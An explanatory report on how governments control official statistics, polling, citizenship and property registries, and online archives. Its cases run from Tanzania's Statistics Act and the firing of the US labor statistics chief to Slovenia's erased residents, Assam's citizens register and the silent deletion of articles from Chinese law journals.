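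## Laws that reserve counting, polling and publishing to the state

Governments use five main tools to block rival figures or control their own:

| Tool | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Researchers need a permit before they ask questions or publish the answers | China's licensing of surveys for foreign clients |
| Criminal penalties | People who publish unapproved or contradictory figures risk fines or prison | Tanzania in 2018 and 2019 |
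| Foreign-agent status | A pollster can keep working but has to label its reports and meet extra rules | Russia's Levada Center |
| Secrecy | The state collects figures but stops publishing them | Russia's detailed trade data from 2022 |
| Appointments and dismissals | A ruler replaces the head of the statistics office | Argentina in 2007 and the United States in 2025 |

Secrecy and dismissals affect only the state's own figures, so neither creates a monopoly by itself.

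### Tanzania's Statistics Act

Tanzania's Statistics Act of 2015 made it a crime to publish "false official statistics" or spread information that would lead to the "distortion of facts", according to Human Rights Watch's *Tanzania Drops Threat of Prison Over Publishing Independent Statistics* (2019). In 2017 police arrested the opposition politician Zitto Kabwe under the act for remarks about the economy.

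In July 2018 Twaweza, a Tanzanian research group, published a phone poll that put President John Magufuli's approval at 55%, down from 96% two years earlier. The state science commission accused the group of polling without a permit, and immigration officials took its director's passport.

Parliament went much further that September with *The Written Laws (Miscellaneous Amendments) (No.3) Act, 2018*. The law defined "statistical information" as any organized quantitative or qualitative information from censuses, surveys or administrative data. A charity's interviews with fifty farmers would probably qualify. Nobody could publish such information without the approval of the Statistician General, who heads the National Bureau of Statistics. Anyone whose findings differed from the bureau's had to consult it before telling the public. The law also banned information "intended to invalidate, distort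 or discredit official statistics". The penalty was a fine of at least ten million shillings (about $4,400), at least three years in prison, or both.

The ban on discrediting official statistics depended on a person's purpose, not on whether the figures were right, so a researcher who correctly showed that the bureau had miscounted could have gone to prison for it.

On 2 October 2018 the World Bank (2018) said it was "deeply concerned" about Tanzania's amendments, which it called out of line with the UN's principles of official statistics and the African Charter on Statistics. Parliament backed down in June 2019, passing new amendments that deleted the fine and prison term and reduced the need for double authorization, according to the LHRC, a Tanzanian human rights group. The Citizen's *It is no longer a crime to publish statistics in Tanzania* reported that people also gained some freedom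 to challenge government figures, though the bureau kept some of its power to approve them.

Outside pressure probably worked because Tanzania wanted money from lenders who needed credible figures. But the retreat did not require the government to publish anything. In spring 2020 it stopped releasing Covid case counts, and it resumed only after Magufuli died in March 2021.

### Permits and missing figures in China

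Under rules that China's statistics bureau issued in 2004, foreign organizations may not run surveys in the country themselves. They must hire a licensed Chinese agency, and the authorities must approve each survey on social questions, including its questionnaire, before it begins.

The rules also apply to ordinary business research. In March 2023 police raided the Beijing office of the Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for investors, and detained five Chinese employees. Beijing's statistics authorities later penalized the firm about $1.5 million for conducting foreign-related investigations without approval. The last of the employees were released in 2025.

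China has also withheld its own figures. In August 2023 the statistics bureau suspended publication of the youth unemployment rate, which had reached a record 21.3% in June. The bureau resumed publication in January 2024 with students removed from the calculation, and the rate was 14.9%. International standards count students who are looking for work, and the timing was suspicious, though there is an argument for leaving students out. The new rate still rose to 18.9% in August 2025. Other figures disappeared with less notice. The civil affairs ministry left the number of cremations out of its report for the last quarter of 2022, when a huge wave of Covid was killing people across the country.

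The statistics bureau's promise in September 2026 to punish anyone who conceals data does not reverse any of this. It is aimed at people who hide figures from the state and does not stop the state from withholding figures from the public.

### Russia's pollster and its missing deaths

The sociologist Yuri Levada ran Russia's best-known polling institute until 2003, when the government installed a new board. He and his staff left and founded what became the Levada Center. In September 2016, less than two weeks before a parliamentary election, the justice ministry declared the center a "foreign agent", a label for organizations that receive money from abroad and engage in what the ministry considers politics. The center had to print the label on its publications. During the 2018 presidential campaign, it withheld its election polls because it feared that publishing them would break the law.

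Levada kept polling after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and it has usually found that more than 80% of Russians approve of President Vladimir Putin. That may help explain why the government let it continue. Some respondents may hide their views, but a high approval rating from an independent pollster still gives Putin's opponents reason to think they are outnumbered.

The government has been more secretive about trade and deaths. In April 2022 the customs service stopped publishing detailed trade figures, and when it resumed, it published only broad categories. Economists could recover much of the detail from trading partners' records. In 2025 the statistics office stopped publishing its monthly counts of births and deaths, which demographers had used to estimate war losses.

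Journalists could still estimate the number of war dead because deaths also appear in other records. The Russian news outlets Mediazona and Meduza used the state's registry of inheritance cases to estimate that about 47,000 Russian soldiers had died by late May 2023. To stop this method altogether, the government would have to close a registry that lawyers and heirs use to settle estates.

### Arrests over the price of a dollar

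Venezuela's central bank stopped regularly publishing inflation figures around the end of 2015. In May 2017 the health minister, Antonieta Caporale, released data showing that infant deaths had risen by 30% in a year. President Nicolás Maduro fired her within days. Two years later the bank published its missing figures, which put inflation in 2018 at about 130,000%.

In mid-2025, with official inflation figures missing again, Venezuelan police arrested about twenty people accused of links to websites that published the black-market price of the dollar. They also detained economists, including Rodrigo Cabezas, who had been finance minister under Maduro's predecessor. Shopkeepers set their prices by the black-market rate, so people could see each day how fast the currency was losing value.

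The arrests closed some of the websites, but shopkeepers still needed an exchange rate. Many turned to the price of digital tokens tied to the dollar, which Venezuelans traded on a foreign cryptocurrency exchange. Maduro stayed in power until American forces captured him about half a year after the arrests, so his case provides little evidence on whether suppressing price information can prevent a revolt.

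### How a published figure helps people protest

The political scientists James Hollyer, Peter Rosendorff and James Vreeland have built a model of how economic data can endanger a dictator. In the model, a citizen knows how her own family is doing, but not whether a bad year is the government's fault or bad luck. Joining a protest costs her an amount κ. If the protest brings down the government, she gains β, but that happens only if enough other people join. In the outcome the three political scientists focus on, protests succeed only against bad governments. She therefore joins if

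P(the government is bad) × β ≥ κ

Suppose κ is 3 and β is 4, so people join a protest if they are at least 75% sure that the government is bad. Half of all governments are bad. In any year, 60% of families do badly under a bad government and 40% under a good one. A protest succeeds only if at least half the population joins.

Without published data, a family that has had a bad year is only 60% sure that the government is bad, so it stays home. Everyone else stays home too, even if the government is bad.

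Now suppose the statistics office publishes a figure that is right about the government 80% of the time, and it shows a failing economy. A family that has had a bad year now puts the odds that the government is bad at 6 to 1, up from 1.5 to 1, so it is 86% sure and joins the protest. A family that has had a good year is 73% sure and stays home. If the government is bad, 60% of the population protests, which is enough to succeed. If the government is good and the figure was wrong, only 40% protest and they fail.

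The figure has to be public to have this effect, because a family that learned it in secret would expect its neighbours to stay home and would stay home too.

Good economic figures don't offset the danger of bad ones, because people who think the economy is doing well would have stayed home anyway. The model therefore predicts that publishing more data makes a dictator less safe overall, provided that protest is already difficult. But the same equations also allow outcomes in which everyone protests, or nobody does, regardless of the figures, which the three political scientists set aside as unrealistic. The model explains how data could help people coordinate but doesn't prove that they will.

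To test the idea, Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland recorded which of 240 statistics the World Bank's main database had for each of 125 countries from 1980 to 2010, and combined the results into an index. The index measures whether figures are available, not whether they are accurate, although the bank tends to leave out figures it doubts. Their *Why do Autocrats Disclose?* (2018) reports that autocracies one standard deviation more open, roughly the distance from the middle of the index to the top sixth, were 38% to 61% more likely to become democracies in a given year. More open autocracies also had more strikes and protests.

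These are correlations. The researchers tried to account for national wealth, growth and earlier upheavals, but could not rule out that some of the more open governments were already liberalizing. The index also ends in 2010, before most people had smartphones they could use to share unofficial figures.

By contrast, openness makes democracies more stable, according to Princeton SPIA's *Q&A* about the three researchers' later book. Voters who learn that a government is doing badly can remove it at the next election, so they have less reason to protest.

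### Why a dictator might publish anyway

Many dictators lose power to their own generals and ministers. Hollyer and colleagues argue that publishing data can protect dictators from these rivals, which would explain why some publish it willingly even though it also helps protesters.

In their second model, the leader takes a share λ of the country's income and the rest of the elite gets 1 − λ. If the elite ousts him, it takes the larger share. But a coup also shows the public that the government is divided, which multiplies the chance *p* of a successful revolt by ω. If a revolt succeeds, the leader and the elite both get nothing. Leaving out an extra reward for staying united, which the full model includes, the elite keeps the leader if

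(1 − *p*)(1 − λ) ≥ (1 − ω*p*)λ

Suppose that λ is 0.6 and ω is 2. If the leader publishes nothing and there is no risk of revolt, the elite gets 0.4 by keeping him or 0.6 by ousting him, so it ousts him. If he publishes enough data to raise the risk of revolt to 25%, both choices are worth 0.3 and the elite has no reason to oust him. He accepts a one-in-four risk of revolt to avoid a certain coup. If a coup would be more likely to bring down the whole government, so that ω is 3, a 14% risk is enough to prevent one, which means a well-entrenched leader can publish less.

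The data fit this argument reasonably well. An autocratic leader's risk of losing power in a coup was 35% to 40% lower when openness was one standard deviation higher. The estimate rests on fewer than 40 coups, so the true reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than half. Leaders who had ruled for a long time, or whose government depended on them personally, disclosed less.

This weakens the claim that controlling information makes rule permanent. A dictator who hides his statistics may be safer from mass protest but less safe from his own colleagues. Secrecy should therefore help him most once his colleagues can no longer threaten him, so a government that stops publishing may already be secure for other reasons. Putin and China's Xi Jinping fit this pattern because both had ruled for about a decade or more when their governments withheld the figures described above. Maduro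 does not fit it, because he had been president for less than three years when Venezuela's central bank stopped regularly publishing inflation figures. The three researchers also found no general tendency for autocracies to publish more when growth was good, so their explanation does not account well for a government that suspends a statistical series just after a record bad result.

### When independent sources close without a ban

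Independent data can also disappear when its funder stops paying. From 1984 the United States funded the Demographic and Health Surveys, whose teams interviewed families in more than 90 countries about births, child deaths and illness. In many poor countries, the surveys were the best check on the government's own health figures. The Trump administration ended the funding in early 2025 as part of its cuts to foreign aid. Private funding later allowed some of the work to continue. Although the governments of those countries had not banned the surveys, some now had fewer outsiders checking their figures.

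Satellite companies can close off access too. After the United States attacked Afghanistan in October 2001, an American military agency bought exclusive rights to the pictures that Ikonos, then the sharpest commercial satellite, took of the country, so journalists and aid groups could not buy them for about two months. In March 2025 the American company Maxar cut off the images it supplied to Ukraine through a US government program, because Washington had suspended Ukraine's access. Access returned within days. So even if a dictator cannot edit a satellite archive, access to it may still depend on another government's decisions.

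Researchers who rely on subscriptions can also lose access to data that is never made secret. In 2022 and 2023, some foreign think tanks and research firms could no longer renew their access to Wind, a Chinese company that sells economic and corporate data. Chinese customers could still buy the data. Researchers who had saved copies kept the old figures but could not add new ones.

### The dismissal of the US labor statistics chief

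On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. President Trump fired the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. The American Statistical Association's *Press Coverage of Firing of BLS Commissioner McEntarfer, August–September 2025* (2025) reproduces his reasons. He called the report "RIGGED in order to make the Republicans, and ME, look bad", and accused her of faking figures before the 2024 election to help Kamala Harris.

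The accusation about the election is hard to believe. In August 2024, less than three months before the vote, McEntarfer's bureau announced that it had overstated job growth by about 818,000 jobs. Someone trying to help Harris would have had good reason to delay that announcement.

The commissioner also plays no part in producing the job estimates and sees them only shortly before their release. The monthly figures come from a survey of employers. Once a year the bureau corrects them using unemployment insurance tax records, which nearly all employers file with state agencies, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026). Anyone who faked the survey results would have to fake the tax records too, or the annual correction would reveal the difference between them.

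In February 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its figure for jobs in March 2025 by 862,000, or 0.5%, compared with an average correction of 0.2% over the previous ten years. It also reduced its estimate of job growth during 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, Reuters reported. Trump was right that the revisions were unusually large. In *BLS revisions to payroll data are concerning*, Horrigan (2025) agrees that their size is a problem, but not that it shows political manipulation. The corrections also undercut the charge that the bureau was trying to make Trump look bad, because its earlier figures had made the job market look better than it was. The next correction may be much smaller. The bureau's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) gave a preliminary estimate in August 2026 of a reduction of 79,000.

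The law did little to protect McEntarfer, who was in her second year, because it gives the commissioner a four-year term "unless sooner removed". Publicity probably did more. The American Statistical Association found articles about her dismissal in 86 news outlets within four days. It found only about eight articles on the 2005 removal of Larry Greenfeld, the head of the Bureau of Justice Statistics, who had refused to alter a summary of findings on police traffic stops. At least 23 organizations issued statements about McEntarfer's dismissal, and her predecessor denounced it, according to Fortune (2025).

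The association thinks the coverage helped stop Trump's first choice to replace her, the economist E.J. Antoni. Antoni had suggested suspending the monthly jobs report while the bureau reviewed its methods, according to Axios' *Trump taps BLS economist to lead the data agency* (2026). The White House withdrew his nomination in September 2025 after some Republicans objected. The Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, an inflation expert who had joined the bureau in 2015, by 51 votes to 47 on 7 August 2026.

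A few hours before that vote, the bureau published the largest downward revisions since the ones that led to McEntarfer's dismissal. Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, reports no evidence that anyone has manipulated the data. This is good evidence that the dismissal did not bring the figures under political control, but it cannot rule out smaller effects, such as a statistician choosing the safer of two defensible methods.

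The bureau's capacity to collect data has suffered more visibly. Mutikani reports that more than a third of its senior positions were vacant at the start of 2026, after years of thin budgets and a wave of layoffs and resignations. The bureau had already reduced the number of prices it collects for the consumer price index and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. During a 43-day government shutdown in 2025, it could not collect the data for October's unemployment rate, which is missing for the first time in the bureau's history. Experts quoted in *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin* (Heckman, 2026) warn that replacing the lost expertise will take time. Such gaps can occur without anyone falsifying a number, and most are permanent, because nobody can go back and ask people whether they were looking for work in October 2025.

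Matsumoto promised that career staff would approve any change in methods and that the bureau would announce it in advance. That safeguard depends on how well the law protects career staff. The administration is moving about 50,000 federal employees into a category called Schedule Policy/Career, which would make them easier to fire. Erica Groshen, who ran the bureau from 2013 to 2017, fears that the category will include statisticians. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s BLS Pick to Contend With Leadership Vacuum, Staff Losses* relays the view that whistleblowers inside the bureau would expose any real tampering, but they would take a much bigger risk if political appointees could fire them easily.

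## Registries that decide who legally exists and what they own

Officials can take away a person's passport, job, vote and house without a trial by deleting that person's registry entry or no longer recognizing it. This harms people individually, whereas false statistics mislead the public about the country as a whole.

A resident with an entry in a population register can get an identity card, which lets her sign an employment contract, register to vote, sell a flat and collect a pension. She usually needs the card to sue the government too, for example to have a notary authorize a lawyer to act for her. So if officials delete her entry, she loses much of what she would need to have it restored.

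Deleting someone from a register of citizens shifts the burden of proof to her. An official who thinks a registered person is a foreigner has to find evidence against the entry, but a person who has been deleted has to prove that she belongs on the register, often with documents held by the government that deleted her.

### Slovenia's erased residents

When Slovenia declared independence from Yugoslavia in June 1991, about 200,000 of its 2 million residents were citizens of other Yugoslav republics. They had six months to apply for Slovenian citizenship, and 171,132 got it. According to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Kurić and Others v. Slovenia* (2012), municipal officials took many of the others off the register of permanent residents on 26 February 1992. The next day, the interior ministry told the municipalities that these people's papers had become invalid, even those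 issued by Slovenian offices.

The government said it had publicized the new law, but the erased residents said they never received any official notice. Many found out they had been erased when they tried to renew a driving licence or passport. Foreigners from outside Yugoslavia kept their residence permits, so an Austrian who had recently settled in Slovenia had a more secure legal status than a Bosnian who had lived there for decades.

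Mustafa Kurić, a shoemaker born in Bosnia, settled in the town of Koper in 1965. He lost most of his papers in a house fire in 1993, and when he asked for new ones, the municipality told him his name was no longer on the register. By his account, the pension office later sent him evidence of his years of work but asked for a certificate of citizenship, which he could not get.

In 2005 the ministry rejected a residence application from Ilfan Ademi, who was born in Macedonia, because he was stateless and the law meant to help erased people covered only citizens of the other former Yugoslav republics. Macedonia had already refused him a passport because he was not its citizen either.

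Slovenia's Constitutional Court ruled in 1999 that the deletions had no legal basis, and in 2003 it ordered the ministry to restore people's residence from the date of the erasure. Parliament passed a law to carry out part of this ruling, but in a 2004 referendum almost 95% of voters rejected it, on a turnout of under 32%. A broader law took effect only in 2010, after the Constitutional Court refused to allow another referendum. Slovenia was a democracy throughout, and its elected politicians and voters kept the erasure going against the orders of judges.

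In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights found that Slovenia had violated the applicants' right to private and family life, denied them an effective remedy and discriminated against them. Two years later it awarded them between 29,400 and 72,770 euros each, according to the American Society of International Law. Slovenia's own compensation scheme paid 50 euros for each month without legal status, so someone erased for eighteen years would get 10,800 euros.

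### The Dominican ruling

A government can also leave an entry in place and change what it means. For most of the twentieth century, the Dominican Republic gave citizenship to almost everyone born there, except diplomats' children and children of foreigners "in transit". A new constitution in 2010 also excluded the children of people living in the country illegally.

In September 2013, the Dominican Republic's Constitutional Court applied much the same exclusion retroactively in *Ruling TC/0168/13* (2013). The court reasoned that migrants without residence papers had always been "in transit", even if they had cut sugar cane in the country for decades. The Dominican civic group Participación Ciudadana (2022) says the ruling revoked the status of people born as far back as 1929, most of them of Haitian descent. The case concerned Juliana Deguis, who was born in 1984. When she went to get her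 identity card, officials kept her Dominican birth certificate.

Eight months later, after protests at home and abroad, the Dominican Republic's Congreso Nacional passed a partial remedy, *Ley No. 169-14* (2014). The law let people whose births were in the civil registry regain their citizenship, even though it called their entries irregular. People born in the country whose parents had never managed to register them had to sign up as foreigners and apply for naturalization later. Only 8,755 signed up before the deadline. Whether people got their citizenship back therefore depended on old entries that the court had declared worthless. Even for people with entries, the remedy was slow, and RFK Human Rights' *Dreams Deferred* (2017) called the law an "unfulfilled promise".

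### Assam's demand for old papers

The government asked all residents of Assam, a state in northeastern India, to prove their citizenship. Many people there believe that large numbers of migrants have come illegally from Bangladesh. To be listed in an updated National Register of Citizens, applicants had to show that they or an ancestor had lived in India before 25 March 1971, for example with an old electoral roll. Those who relied on an ancestor also needed documents proving the relationship.

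The 2018 draft register left out 4,007,707 people, according to Firstpost's *Assam govt to move to Supreme Court again for sample re-verification*. After a round of claims and objections, the final list of August 2019 left out 1,906,657. The number excluded fell by more than half in about a year, which suggests that failing the first check was poor evidence of being a foreigner. The final list named 31,121,004 people, and nearly 400,000 of those left out had filed no claim after the draft, according to Deccan Herald's *NRC jolt for over 19 lakh in Assam*.

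When 33 million people have to take the same test, even a small error rate can exclude many citizens. Suppose 1% of applicants were foreigners, and the test identified 95% of them but also failed 5% of citizens. It would exclude about 314,000 foreigners and 1.63 million citizens. That is close to the actual total, but 84% of the people excluded would be citizens. The total could be the same if 5% of applicants were foreigners and the test rarely failed citizens, so the number of exclusions alone doesn't show how many applicants were foreigners.

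Individual cases suggest that the register contains many errors. Deccan Herald's *A year after Assam's NRC final list* quotes a complaint that the register accepted some parents but rejected their children, and left out thousands of married women over slight mistakes in the certificates linking them to their families. Poor women who married young are less likely to have school or birth certificates in their father's name. Ruling-party politicians complained instead that the list included many foreigners.

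People left out of Assam's citizenship register can appeal to special tribunals, where the law requires them to prove that they are not foreigners. But they need a rejection slip to appeal, and the authorities have not issued any. In July 2026 the state government said in its reply to the Assam Legislative Assembly's *Unstarred Question No. 428* (2026) that India's Registrar General had still not published the final register. That same month, the Supreme Court asked the government to respond to a petition to start the appeals, according to ThePrint's *Assam NRC* (2026).

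A 2019 citizenship law offered some of the excluded another route to citizenship. It covers Hindus and several other religious groups from three neighbouring countries, but not Muslims. Assam's chief minister has said that about 500,000 Bengali Hindus are among the excluded. Global Voices' *Citizenship in limbo* (2026) found that only six people had obtained citizenship this way. One likely reason is that applicants have to say they came from abroad, which is risky for people who have spent years insisting they are Indian.

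### Punishing opponents in Nicaragua

On 9 February 2023 Nicaragua's government put 222 political prisoners on a plane to the United States. Parliament passed a law that day to strip "traitors to the homeland" of their nationality, and the next day a court applied it to the prisoners. A bishop who had refused to board the plane also lost his nationality, as did 94 more people on 15 February, most of them already in exile. None of them had a hearing. The constitution still prohibited the measure, because the amendment to allow it needed a second vote the following year.

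*Exile and civil death* (2023), by the international human rights federation FIDH, reports that officials told at least 43 of the 317 people that their birth certificates, identity records or university files "did not exist". Officials also deleted the birth entries of some victims' children. Vilma Núñez, a human rights lawyer who stayed in Nicaragua, had drawn a pension for 22 years. In March 2023 the social security office told her that she was not in its system, and in June a clinic refused to provide her monthly medicine.

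The ruling also harmed people the court had not named. Ernesto Medina, a former university rector, had inherited a house with his eleven siblings, and the family sold it in 2022. After the ruling, the buyer could not register his purchase because Medina's name was on the deed, and the police later occupied the house.

By September 2024, Nicaraguan courts had stripped 452 people of their nationality, according to the UN Group of Human Rights Experts on Nicaragua (2025). Spain and several Latin American governments offered citizenship to many of them, which let them travel but did not restore their houses or pensions. A petition on behalf of 39 victims has been before the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights since 2023, according to El Salvador Info's *Nicaragua stateless people fight for justice and recognition*. Reed Brody, one of the UN experts, told Rivas in the interview *Reed Brody*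 that a ruling by the International Court of Justice would have a "very significant impact". But another state would have to bring the case, and Nicaragua's government has refused to cooperate even with the UN experts.

### Papers burned at the Kosovo border

In the spring of 1999, Yugoslav and Serbian forces drove hundreds of thousands of ethnic Albanians out of Kosovo and took many people's identity papers on the way. The UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the ICTY (2009), heard 26 Albanian witnesses describe confiscations at the Albanian border or on the road to it. One saw a box of 300 to 400 documents. A Yugoslav soldier testified that his commander had told the men to tear up Albanians' papers so that the owners could not come back.

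Defence lawyers said that refugees had thrown their papers away or handed them over for safekeeping, and that some witnesses had kept theirs. The judges accepted that some people might have discarded their documents but found that confiscation was common practice. They called the confiscation "some of the strongest evidence in the case" that the expulsions served a common purpose. They declined to rely on Patrick Ball's statistical study of killings and refugee movements, partly because it lacked data on where the Yugoslav forces had been. The tribunal convicted five of the six defendants.

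After NATO troops entered Kosovo in June 1999, most refugees went home within weeks because the men who had confiscated their papers no longer controlled the border. Proving who owned what was harder because retreating officials had taken many civil registers and land records to Serbia, which agreed only in 2011 to provide copies.

### How absent Syrians lost their homes

Suppose a couple owned a flat in a rebel-held suburb of Damascus and fled to Lebanon in 2013. They could lose the flat in several ways without ever hearing of a court case.

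Displaced Syrians may have had weak legal title to their property from the start. Human Rights Watch (2018) reported that the state had registered only half of Syria's land and that the war had destroyed several local registries. Any government would need to rebuild these registries, and Syria passed Law 33 in 2017 to do so. But *Reclaiming What Was Taken* (2025), a study by the Dutch peace group PAX based on 40 interviews, found that the law gave owners little time to object and that many displaced owners did not know about the proceedings.

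A man who has moved into the couple's flat can forge a contract in which they sell it to a stranger, a second in which the stranger sells it to someone else, and a third in which he buys it himself. The extra sales make him look like an innocent buyer. He brings witnesses to court, and according to PAX, judges often accepted such testimony without checking signatures or fingerprints. Once the court's decision is final, the rebuilt register lists him as the owner, and PAX found that the real owners had no way to correct it.

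The government could also take the whole neighbourhood. Law 10 of 2018 let it declare any area a redevelopment zone, after which owners had 30 days to prove their claims. Those who failed lost their property without compensation or appeal, according to Human Rights Watch. Qantara's *Syria extends time for post-war property claims under disputed law* reported that President Bashar al-Assad extended the deadline to one year later in 2018. Relatives could claim for an absent owner, but a hired agent needed clearance from the security services. The couple's relatives might have been afraid that applying would draw attention to them.

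To keep their claim, the couple had to hear about the zone in time, have a usable document, find someone in Syria to act for them, get past the security services and convince the land office. If they had a 70% chance of managing each of these five steps, independently of the others, their chance of managing all five was 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Owners who succeeded received shares in the new development, but PAX says they could not sell them.

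Assad said critics had misinterpreted Law 10 to turn Western opinion against him, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria's Law 10… Demographic Change at Home, Concerns in Neighboring Countries*. The longer deadline addressed one objection but did little to help people who risked arrest if they came forward.

The government also used terrorism laws to seize property from suspects and their relatives before any conviction. According to official figures published after Assad's fall, at least 91,000 people had seizure orders against them between 2012 and 2024.

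Assad lost power in December 2024, but the altered registers remained. The new authorities froze property transfers within weeks, partly to stop members of the old regime from selling what they had taken. Several governorates set up committees that could return an occupied house without a trial if the owner had a deed, a registry extract or a court ruling. In May 2025 a decree cancelled seizure orders issued by security agencies, but not those issued by courts. PAX found that the committees worked quickly for people with clear documents, while cases involving forged deeds remained stuck. The couple had a good chance of getting their flat back if they had kept their deed in Lebanon and someone was simply living there, but they probably faced a long lawsuit if the register named the occupant as the owner.

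### One edit, many offices

With paper records, a deletion spreads slowly. Slovenia's pension office still had Kurić's work history fourteen years after the municipality removed him from its register. In a linked digital system, banks, clinics and employers look people up in the same central database, usually by a personal number. One change there can cut off someone's salary, prescriptions and bank account on the same day.

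In April 2025, the Associated Press reported that the Trump administration had put more than 6,000 living immigrants into the US Social Security Administration's database of dead people. Banks and government agencies check names against this database to prevent fraud, so one false entry could cut a person off from all of them. In Assam, about 2.7 million people gave their fingerprints and iris scans while trying to get onto the citizens' register. The authorities then locked this data, and many of these people could not get Aadhaar, the national identity number that Indians use for welfare and banking. Even people on the final list had to wait, and the state announced only in August 2024 that about 935,000 people would get their numbers.

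It isn't clear whether Nicaragua used a linked database. The president of its parliament said each institution had done its part, which suggests that several offices carried out the same order separately. A central system would have removed the need for that cooperation and the chance that a clerk might refuse or forget.

Digital systems can also expose an erasure. Many databases mark an entry as closed instead of wiping it, because other records refer to it. They may also log who made each change and when, and save regular backups. With an old backup, an investigator can find the missing people in minutes:

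erased people = people in the old copy − people in the current copy − registered deaths and departures

Slovenia's official count of the erased was 18,305 in 2002. The interior ministry counted again after upgrading its computer system and in January 2009 reported 25,671, 40% more. The upgrade is the most likely reason for the increase. The government also said it had moved the erased people into a separate register of foreigners without permits, so the deletion produced a list of victims.

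Logs and backups help only if an auditor, a court or a later government can read them. An administrator with enough access can alter a log, which is why Estonia makes its registry logs tamper-evident. Residents can protect themselves a little by keeping a dated extract of their own entry, preferably with a copy abroad.

### Getting back on the register

| Case | Time until the first remedy | Result | Records that helped |
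|---|---|---|---|
| Slovenia, 1992 | 7 years | Many regained status, but others left for good | Old register entries, work and pension files |
| Kosovo, 1999 | About 3 months | Most refugees returned | Registers later copied from Serbia |
| Dominican Republic, 2013 | 8 months | Partial, mainly for people already registered | Birth entries |
| Assam, 2019 | None by July 2026 | No appeals against the final list | Old electoral rolls, in the earlier claims round |
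| Nicaragua, 2023 | None | Citizenship offers from other countries only | None so far |
| Syria, 2012–2024 | Weeks after Assad's fall | Some homes returned | Deeds, registry extracts and court rulings |

The fastest reversals came after the officials responsible had lost control of the territory. Where those officials stayed in control, victims needed judges whom the government would eventually obey, and the delay did lasting harm. In January 2009, 13,426 of Slovenia's erased people still had no legal status there, and officials did not know where they were living. In the first eleven months after the 2010 law was published, only 173 people applied for new residence permits under it. Many of the others had probably settled elsewhere or died.

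Surviving records rarely helped people unless the rules let them use those records. Ana Mezga, a Croatian who had moved to Slovenia in 1979, lost her status in the erasure. In November 2004 the pension office confirmed that it had records of her working in Slovenia. A month later the ministry closed her case, partly because she had not proved that she had lived there continuously since December 1990. Under the 2010 law, officials had to consider a person's family, work and social ties as a whole and excuse absences that the erasure had caused. Mezga got her permit in March 2011, nineteen years after she lost her status.

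## Deleting and editing online records in China, Russia and the United States

When Lavrenty Beria fell from power, Soviet subscribers had to cut his article out of their encyclopedias. A website's operator can remove an article for every reader at once without telling them. But readers can copy a web page in seconds, so an online record often survives if someone outside copied it in time.

People who control online records have six main ways to keep others from reading them:

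| Technique | What happens | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion at the source | The holder takes a record off its website | Dead links and citations to a missing page |
| Silent editing | The holder changes or drops part of a database and leaves the rest | Gaps in numbering, or a mismatch with an older copy |
| Removal from search | The record stays online but searches no longer find it | A saved link still opens the record |
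| Restriction by location or login | Only some users can open the record | Users in different places see different things |
| Legal closure of the holder | A court or ministry bans the organization | The ruling, which is usually public |
| Blocking of web archives | A website stops archives from copying it, or a government stops people from reading the copies | A series of dated copies that suddenly ends, or an archive that opens only from abroad |

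Silent editing is the hardest to notice, because the page still works and readers have no reason to look for another version.

### The missing law articles

Glenn Tiffert, a historian of Chinese law, owned paper copies of articles from 1950s Chinese law journals. He was about to throw them away because his library paid for databases that supposedly contained the same articles. He checked first on a hunch, according to Graeme Smith of the Australian National University.

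In *Peering down the Memory Hole* (2019), Tiffert compared the printed issues of *Political-Legal Research* and *Law Science*, the two leading law journals of the time, with the online versions. For 1956 to 1958, the databases lacked 63 articles, which made up more than 8% of the articles and 11% of the pages, according to a review of the study on the legal website Jotwell. The missing articles were therefore about a third longer than average, and many had appeared first in their issues.

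CNKI, China's largest academic database, and a social science database sponsored by the Chinese government both offered the journals. Both were missing the same 63 articles, which they had carried earlier, according to the History News Network. If each platform had lost 63 of nearly 800 articles at random, only about five of the losses would have matched. The most likely explanation is that both followed the same instructions.

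The online tables of contents showed no gaps. On one platform, a careful reader could have noticed a jump in page numbers, such as one article ending on page 20 and the next beginning on page 31. The other platform left out page numbers, so its readers did not have that clue.

The removals distorted the record of the debate. In the printed journals, some jurists argued for independent judges, the presumption of innocence and law that stood above politics and class. Others asked whether a socialist state could inherit older laws. After the Communist Party turned against such views, the journals filled with denunciations of the people who held them. The censors removed most of one side of this argument, along with evidence of how the party had treated the people who made it. Someone reading only the databases could conclude that few Chinese jurists had ever seriously proposed these ideas. According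 to beSpacific's *On The Fragility of Our Knowledge Base*, the most heavily censored author was Yang Zhaolong, a legal scholar who later received a twelve-year prison sentence.

Tiffert also found 87% of the pages from 1978 and 1979 missing from *Studies in Law*, another influential journal. China began to rebuild its legal system in those years, after Mao's death.

Tiffert wrote a program to test whether a computer could pick out the articles the censors would want to remove. He reported a success rate of 95%. If that is the share of all articles it sorted correctly, the program did only slightly better than one that removed nothing, which would have been right about 92% of the time. Even so, a rough program could save censors much of the reading.

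Few libraries outside China own complete printed sets of the journals, and those that do may be afraid to publish them because American copyright on a foreign article from 1957 can last until the end of 2052. Rebecca Tushnet, the law professor who wrote the Jotwell review, thinks libraries would have a strong defence under fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent, but a library would have to risk a lawsuit to test it.

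### Court judgments that disappeared

In 2014 China's Supreme People's Court ordered courts to post most of their decisions on a public website, China Judgments Online. By June 2023 they had posted 141 million. Official reports presented the site's size and popularity as evidence of growing trust in Chinese courts, according to *Rolling Back Transparency in China's Courts* (Liebman, Stern and colleagues, 2023).

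The largest removals came in 2021. The South China Morning Post reported that about 11 million of 117 million judgments went offline within three months, including every death penalty verdict from the Supreme People's Court. Officials called this a "migration", and according to ChinaFile they may have reposted some of the cases later. That July, all the judgments on crimes against state security, such as subversion, disappeared too. The site had listed more than 640 of them earlier that year, according to the human rights group Dui Hua (2021).

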